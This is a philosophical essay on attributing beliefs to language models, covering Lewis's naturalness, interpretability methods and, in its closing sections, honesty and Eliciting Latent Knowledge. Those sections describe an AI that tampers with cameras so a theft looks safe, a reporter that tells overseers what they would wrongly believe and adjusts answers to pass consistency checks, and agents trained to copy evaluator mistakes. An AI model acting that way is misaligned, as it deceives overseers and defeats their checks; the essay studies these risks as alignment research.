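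Lewis's sketch swaps single possibilities, as in the second column. Williams points out that this fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted. On that theory, Karl should ignore that hitting the seesaw would be a sign that he is in the void, because hitting it cannot bring the void about. In the second column his credence in the void is 0.5 whatever he does, so hitting is worth −52.5, not hitting is worth −50, and he would leave the seesaw alone. But Williams shows that exchanging the two background worlds completely, as in the third column, restores the puzzle. Hitting is again worth 2.7 and not hitting −2, and this Karl is almost certain that there is nothing over the horizon, does not mind, and dreads an ordinary world.

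How much of the world we can rearrange in the beliefs we attribute to Karl depends on what counts as his evidence and actions. If he sees the stars themselves, and not just patterns of light, only his beliefs about what lies beyond them can be strange. A purely conversational language model receives and produces only text, which leaves far more room for strange attributions. We could even leave its credences undefined for everything except text, which is roughly what a skeptic means by saying that such a model has no beliefs about bridges.

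### Lewis's answer

If any collection of things counts as sharing a property, there are countless properties, but only some of them mark real similarities. Lewis called these natural. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which is far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or a piece of a spoon. The best-known unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and we could ever come across it, or if it is blue and we could not. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue.

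Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the most natural properties are fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. Silver things, for example, form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things, and grue things form the least natural class of the four.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added to the principle of charity that if two attributions fit a subject's behavior equally well, the one with the more natural contents is better, other things being equal. So we should say that Karl believes emeralds are green, and that he wants a long life rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday.

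Lewis also used naturalness to answer a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke invented "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for numbers above some limit. If nobody has ever asked a student to add numbers that large, why do we say she has been adding and not quadding? She may have no settled disposition to do either, since she might just complain that the problem is too hard. Lewis thought addition was the default interpretation because it is the more natural operation. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to do something that counted against that interpretation, such as deciding to quadd to tease some philosophers.

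Lewis thought naturalness was "part of what it is" for a property to feature in the contents of our attitudes. He was not claiming that people happen to like natural properties, or that interpreters should guess that they do. Interpretationists say much the same about consistency. So an interpreter who follows Lewis cannot discover that a model's beliefs are mostly about natural properties, just as Ines could not discover that Tomo respects simple logic.

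This rules out the glass bridge, but it does not help much with ties between more sensible attributions. Lewis admitted that undetached rabbit parts are only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Lena's credence of 0.5 in rain is no more natural than Omar's 0.8.

### Whose similarities?

Philosophers usually read Lewis as saying that a word refers to the most natural property that roughly fits our use of it. Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed this. Lewis said in his 1984 paper that he was discussing words only because Putnam did, and that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires.

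Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives naturalness an indirect role. It affects which beliefs are reasonable and therefore which beliefs a charitable interpreter attributes, and those beliefs help determine what words mean. He also thinks two kinds of naturalness are involved. One matters to physics and metaphysics, and the other to learning, because it determines which generalizations we may draw from a limited number of cases. Color is not very natural in the first sense, but we can easily generalize about it.

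The difference matters if we want to use simplicity to choose an interpretation. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argued that Lewis's proposal has severe limitations. One of his cases, as Weatherson describes it, is an interpretation that can be very natural and that makes all our ordinary sentences truths about a mathematical structure. Weatherson replies that this interpretation cannot explain what we do. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge, and a truth about a mathematical structure would give him no reason to do that.

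It is also unclear why similarities in physics should determine what a person is thinking, since cats and bridges are far removed from quarks. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) considers three alternatives. We could accept that some large-scale properties are highly natural in their own right, treat comparisons of naturalness as basic instead of deriving them from definitions, or let the standard be parochial.

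A parochial standard would be a problem when interpreting a mind that sorts things differently from us. Suppose the trucking company's model learned about bridges from county reports and treats bridges as alike when the reports describe them in similar language. When a new bridge opens, we would predict the model's behavior better by asking which bridges have similar reports than which are equally strong. Lewis can allow for this wherever the model's behavior already shows the unusual pattern. But if its behavior so far fits both patterns, his principle favors interpreting the model as sorting bridges by strength, which may lead to the wrong prediction.

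We could use the model's own standards of similarity instead. Lewis objected to defining naturalness by what appears in our thoughts, because we can't say what someone is thinking until we interpret them. This objection is weaker for a language model, because we can measure how similar its activations are before we interpret them.

### Measuring naturalness in a model

One possible measure of simplicity is description length. Qiu and colleagues used it when they counted the bits needed to describe a set of answers to someone with the same model. But length depends on the language. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things we could come across and green things we could not, "green" takes longer to define than "grue".

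Another measure is whether a weighted sum of a model's activations can detect the property. Suppose one activation is high when a text is about rain and another is high when it is about cold. A weighted sum can pick out the texts about rain, but not those about exactly one of the two, so this test excludes some gerrymandered properties. But a property can easily pass by accident. If we have only 1,000 texts and each gives us 4,096 activations, a weighted sum and a threshold can almost always separate the texts however we label them, even at random. The weighted sum therefore has to work on new texts as well, and many properties other than truth will also meet that requirement.

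Researchers have also relied on prominence, which is roughly how much a property makes the activations vary. It led CCS to detect the word "Banana" and other methods to detect political leaning. Prominence depends on which texts researchers choose. Suppose that true and false claims differ by 2 units along one direction in the activations, and that adding a certain word moves them by 6 units along another. If a property moves the activations by d units and a proportion q of the texts have it, it contributes d²q(1 − q) to the variance. When half the claims are true and half the texts contain the word, truth contributes 1 and the word contributes 9. When only 1% of the texts contain the word, it contributes about 0.36, so truth is more prominent. The model is the same in both cases, so prominence in a set of texts cannot determine what it believes.

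The remaining measure is agreement between models. If networks with different designs and training data sort things in the same way, their categories probably reflect something in the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations converge on a shared picture of reality as the models become more capable, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave photographs to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared which items were close neighbors in each model's representations. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

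Later tests have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) showed that one text model's representations can be translated into another's without matched examples, which would be very hard if the two shared little structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks are larger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations, although the same items still tended to be neighbors in different models.

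This agreement would help against Putnam's swaps. Suppose a model's activations place cats close to dogs and far from bridges. An interpretation on which "cat" applies to cherries should then apply "dog" to something similar to cherries and "bridge" to something very different, and few arbitrary swaps will do that. But models can agree about which things are similar and disagree about what is true. Two models could both place the Harrow Mill bridge near other old stone bridges and disagree about whether it can carry a truck. Models trained on much the same web pages may also share mistakes, and they probably all represent common opinion as well as truth.

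### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result in 2018 that limits what simplicity can do. They studied how to infer what people want from what they do, when people may be irrational. They described an agent by pairing a goal with a planning method, which turns goals into behavior. A pair fits if applying the method to the goal produces exactly what the agent does. If we allow any planning method, every possible goal belongs to some pair that fits, so we cannot infer the goal from behavior alone.

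It is natural to hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Here are four pairs that could fit the trucking company's model.

| Goal | Planning method |
|---|---|
| Deliver goods safely and cheaply | Usually chooses well, with some mistakes |
| Produce exactly the routes it does produce | Always chooses perfectly |
| None | Produces these routes whatever the goal |
| Deliver goods as dangerously and expensively as possible | Chooses as the first method would for the opposite goal |

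Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Any pair that fits lets us calculate the behavior, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. But adding a few lines of code to that description gives us the second or third pair. For example, if the shortest description of the model's routes takes a million bits and the extra lines take 200, each of these pairs needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The sensible pair cannot be much shorter, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably longer, because it also has to specify where the goal ends and the planning method begins. Adding a few lines that reverse both the goal and the method turns the first pair into the fourth, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between these two either.

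The theorem ignores small fixed differences in program length, which depend on the programming language. It also assumes that any planning method is possible, however irrational. But it assumes we know what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that to get an answer, we have to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a reasonable goal, and that we cannot learn these from behavior alone. For instance, we might assume that the model does not reliably choose the worst route when the choice is easy, which rules out the fourth pair. Lewis's principles would supply other assumptions. He would judge the naturalness of the goal separately, which counts against the second pair, because its goal is a list of a million bits. The third pair has a very simple goal but gives the model no reason for anything it does,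 so it fails the principle of rationalization.

Requiring rationality and natural contents does not rule out every absurd attribution. Suppose the model always chooses the route that it thinks gives a truck the best chance of arriving. We could say instead that it wants trucks to end up in the river, and that it gives a crash on each route the probability we thought it gave a safe arrival. The same choices would be just as rational, and rivers and crashes are as natural as deliveries. We reject this attribution because nothing in the model's training text suggests that trucks crash on good roads, and because we doubt that training it to make deliveries would make it want them to fail. An interpreter who knew only which routes the model chose could not appeal to either reason.

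## Can a model's internal mechanism choose between rival attributions?

An interpreter can observe the routes a language model chooses, and she can also record its activations and change them while it works. This suggests another way to break ties. When two attributions fit the model's behavior equally well, we could prefer the one whose beliefs correspond to internal states that cause the behavior.

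Suppose the trucking company's model sends heavy trucks over the Harrow Mill bridge only when the delivery is very valuable. It may have a credence of 0.6 that the bridge will hold, or it may have a credence of 0.9 and think a collapse would be six times as bad as it would be on the first attribution. Both attributions predict the same choices, because (0.4 × 1)/0.6 = (0.1 × 6)/0.9. But the model may have one activation that rises with good news about the bridge and another that rises with how bad an accident would be. If the first activation is as high as it is when the model considers whether a ten-sided die will land on a number other than ten, that favors the credence of 0.9.

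Pure interpretationists can use this evidence too, because it helps them predict what the model would do in cases nobody has tried. The two views part only if the attributions would still be tied after every possible test of behavior. Dennett would then say that no fact makes one of them right. On a hybrid view, there could still be such a fact, and an interpreter would look for it in three steps:

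1. Find the attributions that make the best sense of the model's behavior and evidence.
2. For each belief in them, look for an internal state that changes with the relevant evidence and helps to cause the actions that the belief is meant to explain.
3. Prefer the attribution whose beliefs have such states. If neither has them, or both do, the tie remains.

A representationalist would start with a model's internal states, whereas a hybrid interpreter considers them last. Even so, on the hybrid view, two models that behaved identically in every situation could have different beliefs. Schwitzgebel would object that we would then need another word for what the two models have in common. The hybrid interpreter can reply that the models share every belief on which the best attributions agree. Lewis would probably be comfortable with the hybrid view, since he wanted the best scheme to identify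 beliefs with physical states.

### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers adds a third kind of interpreter to Davidson's and Lewis's, one who starts from the computational facts about a neural network, including its weights, activations and history. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network they run, whereas nobody could in practice collect all the physical facts about Karl, the person Lewis's interpreter tries to understand.

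Chalmers argues that we need to find the propositions a model represents, not just the concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is different from wanting one. Chalmers proposes a thought log that would record these attitudes. An entry might record that a chess program wants to win, has a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so wants to make that move. A complete log might never end, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the Moon is cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the Moon. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgments, or the most important attitudes.

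Most philosophical theories hold that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, its use, or both. A state carries information about bridges if it varies with facts about bridges under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. Its use is what it leads the system to do. Chalmers judges existing methods partly by which of these they rely on.

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped saying "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. They also edited the layer they found so that the model said "Rome" and advised people to fly there to see the tower. But a prompt like "Rome has a tower called" did not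 produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit did not install a belief with all the usual connections. The method also requires researchers to choose each fact in advance.

Sparse autoencoders find features in a model's activations without a list prepared in advance. They are small networks that describe the activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic applied one with 34 million features to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. The method mostly finds concepts rather than claims, so it does not show whether the model believes that the bridge is open. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers avoids this problem, since the reasoning is already in sentences, but that reasoning often misstates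 why the model gave its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool identifies the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize" by measuring each activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. This helps in choosing between rival attributions because it separates states that can influence what the model says from unused information. But a model, like an actor, can be ready to say something it does not believe. And if the tool finds both "bridge" and "collapse", we still do not know whether the model expects the bridge to collapse or has ruled that out.

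### Directions that track truth

Research on truth comes closer to belief, because a state that marks a statement as true or false is about a proposition, as a belief is. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected simple, uncontroversial true and false statements and averaged a model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the activations that also separated true from false statements on other topics. When they moved the activations for a false statement along this direction, the model became more likely to call the statement true.

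In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) asked whether such directions also respond to other statements in the prompt. One test question was whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt could include premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" before an answer. The table shows the average output on Llama 2 7B of one probe that they trained without premises.

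| What comes before the answer | If the premises support it | If the premises contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The premises, described as correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| The premises, described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

This is roughly how a believer's credences should move. But an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, typically changed this probe's output about as much as a relevant premise did. Training a probe on examples with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant premises to a little over half that of relevant ones.

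Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the larger Llama 2 13B. They left the premises in the prompt but moved their activations toward "false" in layers 8 to 14. Answers that followed from the premises then scored as less likely to be true, by at most about ten percentage points, and answers that conflicted with the premises scored as more likely. The researchers computed these scores using the same direction along which they had moved the activations, so the experiment shows that one such state influences another, but not that it changes the model's output. Marks and Tegmark's experiment is better evidence of an effect on output.

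Together, these results make it plausible that models have states that respond to evidence, influence one another and affect answers. It is less clear whether these states are beliefs. When Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo, the one fine-tuned to follow instructions seemed more likely to treat earlier statements in a prompt as true, even if they conflicted with its own assessment. Its activations may therefore record what is assumed in the conversation.

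### Is looking inside enough?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that models have beliefs but doubt that research on models' internal mechanisms can discover those beliefs. In their view, finding a state with these methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to have the corresponding mental state.

To show that it is not necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker who usually produces sentences by shortcuts, such as swapping some words in a sentence she remembers. A module in her brain applies the full rules of grammar, but only occasionally, to check and correct the shortcuts. They say that she follows the rules whenever she speaks, because the rules have shaped her shortcuts. Someone who watched her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The module need not be in her head, since a linguist who corrected her could do the same job. Likewise,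 a model might reason by a logical rule although nobody could find the rule in its activations.

To show that it is not sufficient, they consider researchers who find the image that most strongly activates one neuron in a network that identifies animals. The researchers say the image shows a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers themselves called it a snout. In another example, your neurons light up in the shape of Argentina whenever you think of Aristotle, but this would not show that you were thinking of Argentina.

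These arguments are strong against reading a model's beliefs straight from its activations. The hybrid interpreter has a more modest aim. She already has two attributions and wants to know which has a matching cause. She can also test whether the neuron responds to many kinds of snout and whether suppressing it makes the network miss dogs. Cappelen and Dever accept that further facts like these, with philosophical argument, could settle what a state represents. Their example of the speaker is harder to answer. It suggests that a matching state is evidence for an attribution, but that its absence is at most weak evidence against it.

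Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods do not rule out enough alternatives to belief. One alternative is acceptance, or treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A dispatcher planning a very expensive delivery might accept that a bridge is closed, although she believes it is open. Acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and are fairly coherent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake them for beliefs. To tell them apart, we have to vary the circumstances. A belief should change with the evidence and stay the same when only the consequences of a mistake change.

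They support their case with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that whole-body signals occur mainly in communication and that prey affects only a small area of the body. They then applied local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

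Friedman and Duede do not reject research on mechanisms, and the hybrid view can accept their advice. Researchers could track a truth direction while making the consequences of a collapse worse and keeping the evidence about the bridge the same. But the internal measurement means little without the change of circumstances, so studying mechanisms cannot replace the interpreter's first step.

### Several mechanisms for one behavior

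Even when we know everything about a network, we may be able to describe its mechanism in several ways. Suppose a tiny network has to determine whether exactly one of two bridges, A and B, is open. Its inputs are 1 for an open bridge and 0 for a closed one. One neuron computes A − B and another B − A. The network then replaces any negative result with 0, adds the two numbers and outputs yes if the total is above 0.

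| Open bridges | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |
| B only | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | No |

At least two descriptions of the neurons fit every row. If we count a neuron as "on" only when its value is 1, the first neuron represents "A is open and B is closed", the second represents "B is open and A is closed", and the network outputs yes if either is on. If we count a neuron as "on" unless its value is −1, the first represents "A is open or B is closed", the second represents "B is open or A is closed", and the network outputs yes unless both are on.

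We can test the two descriptions by intervening on the network. Suppose only B is open, and we change the first neuron from −1 to 1, the value it has when only A is open. Both neurons are now on under either description, so the first description predicts yes and the second predicts no. The total is 2, so the network outputs yes, and the first description is better.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that interventions do not always help this much. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same problem, searched all of its parts, and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each solve the problem perfectly alone. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They then tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network where intervening always had the effect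 the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

The median number of explanations, counted as interpreted circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several problems at once reduced the number, at least up to four problems, which gives some hope that models that do many things with the same states will have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can pick a single explanation, since it would be odd to dismiss a very different one for needing one more neuron.

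The two descriptions of our tiny network agree about its answer and differ only about the intermediate steps. An interpreter who attributed beliefs only about whether exactly one bridge was open could ignore this difference, but it would matter for a thought log that included every step.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Méloux and colleagues found matches that assigned an algorithm's variables to particular groups of neurons. Researchers often allow more flexible matches, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. They use a mapping to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, change a variable, and translate back to see whether the network behaves as the algorithm would after the same change.

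Suppose one layer of a network contains a single number, and the network says yes when this number is above 5. Four questions about bridges produce four different numbers. Someone claims that the network works by checking whether a question has an even or odd number of words, and proposes this mapping:

| Question | Activation | Answer | Number of words | Second variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | Even | Blue |
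| 2 | 4 | No | Odd | Red |
| 3 | 6 | Yes | Even | Red |
| 4 | 9 | Yes | Odd | Blue |

The proposed algorithm outputs yes for "even, red" and "odd, blue", and no for the other pairs. To test it, we change "even" to "odd" for question 1. The pair is now "odd, blue", which the table translates back to 9, and the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, but only because we chose the table to make it work, so we have learned nothing about whether the network counts words.

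*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, we can match any algorithm to any network that gives the same answers, provided the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it.

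The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, and that mapping may work only for the inputs used to build it. But Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With complicated mappings, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

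We can avoid this result by allowing only some mappings, such as linear ones, which use only weighted sums of activations. In our example, a weighted sum and a threshold can divide the four numbers at only one point, so they can separate the numbers for "no" (2 and 4) from those for "yes" (6 and 9), but not those for "even" (2 and 6) from those for "odd" (4 and 9). In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with a model of 410 million weights, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and improved roughly as the model learned the task. Linear mappings therefore seem to detect something the model acquired in training. But there is evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, so this restriction could also make us miss real states.

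The restriction to linear mappings can also affect which beliefs we attribute. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and used nonlinear probes to find, from its internal states, which squares held black or white pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if the categories were the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Since the players normally alternate, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. Preferring linear mappings gives us a reason to say that the network represents "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". Someone who thought that the two descriptions stated the same facts would deny that they attribute different beliefs.

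### Which ties can mechanism break?

Evidence about a model's mechanism is most useful when rival attributions imply different causes. In Jones and Brown's dispute about the company's model, for example, researchers could alter the activations for weather and urgency separately and see which alteration changes the route. This could settle a question about cases nobody has tested, if they have identified those activations correctly.

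Looking inside a model may sometimes show that two attributions really are tied. We imagined that the model had separate activations for how likely the bridge was to hold and how bad a collapse would be. If it had instead learned a single number for how risky the crossing was, nothing inside would favor a credence of 0.6 over 0.9, or the reverse. Similarly, if researchers looked for a state representing the chosen animal in the guessing game and found none, they would have more reason to think the model had not chosen one.

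Other ties between rival attributions reappear when we ask what an internal state represents. Suppose an activation rises when reports describe a bridge as sound, and makes the model more likely to send trucks over it. We would say the activation represents a safe arrival, but someone who thinks the model wants its trucks to end up in the river could say it represents a crash. The activation has the same causes and effects on both accounts, so intervening on it cannot show which is right, and we have to rely on the principle of charity to choose.

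An intervention also cannot rule out the belief that the bridge will hold until 2900 and then turn to glass. To reject that attribution, we still have to prefer more natural contents, just as we had to restrict the mappings before a match between an algorithm and a network could be informative.

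## What can honesty mean if rival attributions remain tied?

Developers often want a model to say what it believes, particularly about things they cannot check. But some rival attributions may remain tied after every test of the model's behavior, every appeal to naturalness and every look at its activations. In those cases, it is unclear what an honest report would have to match.

### The diamond in the vault

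In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that look good. But a plan might look good only because it swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. The predictor seems to know about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict the footage correctly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the AI to tell us.

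The obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on cases so simple that people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator puts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and says whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.
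- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted footage would conclude, and says that.

The two reporters give the same answers in training, because people judge those cases correctly. After a theft that leaves no visible trace, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is safe. If people do misjudge some training cases, the simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

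Consistency across many cases might expose the simulator. Suppose reading one spot in the computer's memory over and over can corrupt the camera. The predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance to tampering by this method and a 1% chance to the AI really saving the diamond. The human overseers notice the memory access but don't understand it, and think each has a 1% chance. The diamond will then look safe about half the time. Whenever it does, tampering and a real rescue are equally good explanations by the overseers' estimates, so across all cases the simulator reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a rescue 1% of the time, and its reports of the two are independent. An overseer might notice the odd pattern in the simulator's answers. But Christiano and colleagues also describe a reporter that anticipates such checks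 and adjusts its answers to pass them.

### Is there anything to translate?

The direct translator can exist only if there is a fact about what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and say that until somebody solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They look for signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the AI's calculations that reliably tracks the diamond and helps the AI predict well. The Alignment Research Center published their report and later offered prizes for solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to questions "where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model", and assumes that some correct mapping exists between the predictor's model of the world and ours.

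If no fact settles which of the attributions tied for best is correct, each would have its own direct translator, and none would be the honest one. The human simulator would still be well defined, since it depends only on what people would conclude. Developers could train a reporter to behave like one of the translators, but they could not say that it had revealed what the predictor already knew.

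The vault is probably not such a case. If we said the predictor believed the diamond was safe, we could not explain how it foresaw what the camera would show after the tampering. Every good attribution therefore includes the belief that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator misreports that belief on all of them, even if they differ in other ways.

ARC also considers a harder version, in which the tampering cuts the cameras and controls off from the world so completely that nothing anyone does afterwards reveals the theft. We could then say the predictor believes that diamonds continue to exist when a camera loses track of them, or that it has no view about what happens to them after that. Both attributions fit every prediction it makes from then on. The case resembles Karl's void over the horizon, and we could say that the predictor believes the diamond is in the robber's bag only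 if we preferred natural contents.

### Why rewarding good answers cannot guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and probabilities for each variable given those that affect it. They represent an agent's beliefs as another causal model with the same variables but possibly different arrows and probabilities. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if no other answer is more probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed.

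One of their examples is a football referee who relies on his linesman to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesman is nearly always right but makes a mistake, the referee's call is honest and false. Another referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores a correct report. His call is also honest and false, but the fault lies in his model of the world.

An honest answer, in this sense, is the agent's best guess. If an agent has a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.35 in fog and 0.25 in rain, its honest answer is "sun", even though it thinks this is probably wrong. If two answers tie for most probable, either is honest. The definition therefore allows for ties within one set of beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has only one set.

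In the main example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they can reward an answer about sunshine only when it agrees with the best guess of an evaluator, either a person or a program.

Suppose the evaluator judges by temperature alone, and in the training reports every warm day was sunny and every cool day was cloudy. The table compares an agent that gives its own best guess from all three measurements with one that says what the evaluator would think.

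| | Really sunny? | Evaluator's guess | Honest agent | Agent that copies the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm day in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cool day in training | No | No | No | No |
| Cold, bright day after training | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator. Their theorem concerns indifferent training strategies, which, for all the developers know, could produce any agent that does as well as possible in training. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other circumstances, an indifferent strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

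The proof compares an agent whose goal is to give the answer most likely to be true with one whose goal is to match the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the goal of matching the evaluator therefore gets a perfect training score, and an indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. When the evaluator makes a mistake, the two goals require different answers.

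A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that does as well as possible is then dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns the best score. The theorem needs extra assumptions, including that the agent's answers don't affect anything in the world that its reward depends on.

The main theorem shows only that training may fail, not how likely failure is. Gradually adjusting a network's weights might usually favor honest agents, but the developers would need some reason to believe that it does. The theorem also doesn't cover rewards that depend on what happens inside the model. ARC suspected in its prize announcement that developers would have to "open up the black box" in this way.

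Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, that it divides the world into the same variables as the developers, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. They accept that the problem may be hard even to define without a shared set of variables, and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model of the world.

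### How an interpretationist reads the theorem

The theorem might seem to be a problem for interpretationists. If behavior settles what an agent believes, and the honest agent and the evaluation simulator behave alike, how can only one of them be reporting its beliefs?

The two agents behave alike only in training. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by what it would do under every possible change to its environment, including changes that never happen. By this definition, the two agents differ from the start, just as a fragile cup differs from a sturdy one before anyone drops either. An interpretationist who counts all of an agent's dispositions can therefore accept the theorem. It shows that training reveals too few dispositions to tell the agents apart, which is a case of underdetermination.

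If the evaluator were right in every possible circumstance, the theorem wouldn't apply, and the two agents would always give the same answers. A representationalist could still ask whether an agent worked out its answer from the weather or from what the evaluator would think. An interpretationist who considered only answers would find no difference between the agents.

It is harder to explain why the simulator's answer on the cold, bright day counts as dishonest. In their proof, Friedl and colleagues assume that the simulator has an accurate model of the world. But an interpretationist has to get the simulator's beliefs from its dispositions, and two attributions fit its answer. It may believe that the day is sunny and want to match the evaluator. Or it may want to tell the truth and believe, like the evaluator, that cold days are cloudy, in which case it is honest but mistaken. Lewis's principle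 of charity favors the accurate belief, because the simulator has evidence of sunshine, but his principle of manifestation favors the mistaken one, because beliefs normally show in what someone says.

Looking at more of the agent's dispositions would probably settle which attribution is correct. Suppose the agent learns that the evaluator's thermometer is stuck at a high reading. If it wants to match the evaluator, it will now say the day is sunny, though it has learned nothing new about the weather. If it sincerely believes that cold days are cloudy, it has no reason to change its answer. So dispositions outside training can distinguish a dishonest agent from an honest one, including one that is honest but mistaken.

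### Three attributions and a driver's question

The definition in Friedl and colleagues requires an agent's answers to match a single model of its beliefs. But several models of its beliefs might fit equally well after all such tests. Before consistency training, the trucking company's language model leaned toward three claims that cannot all be true, and the engineers could remove the contradiction by giving up any one of them. We can treat each repair as a separate attribution of beliefs.

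| Claim | No Work | Poor Work | Good Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county strengthened the Harrow Mill bridge last year. | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the county strengthened the bridge, it can carry a twenty-ton truck. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bridge can carry a twenty-ton truck. | No | No | Yes |
| The long road is safe for a twenty-ton truck. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the model sends twenty-ton trucks along the long road. No Work and Poor Work explain this by the model's belief that the bridge is too weak, and Good Work explains it by a desire to spare drivers the steep approach to the bridge. Suppose also that no question, task or look inside the model would favor one attribution over another. If a driver asks whether the bridge can carry his twenty-ton truck and the model says no, is it being honest?

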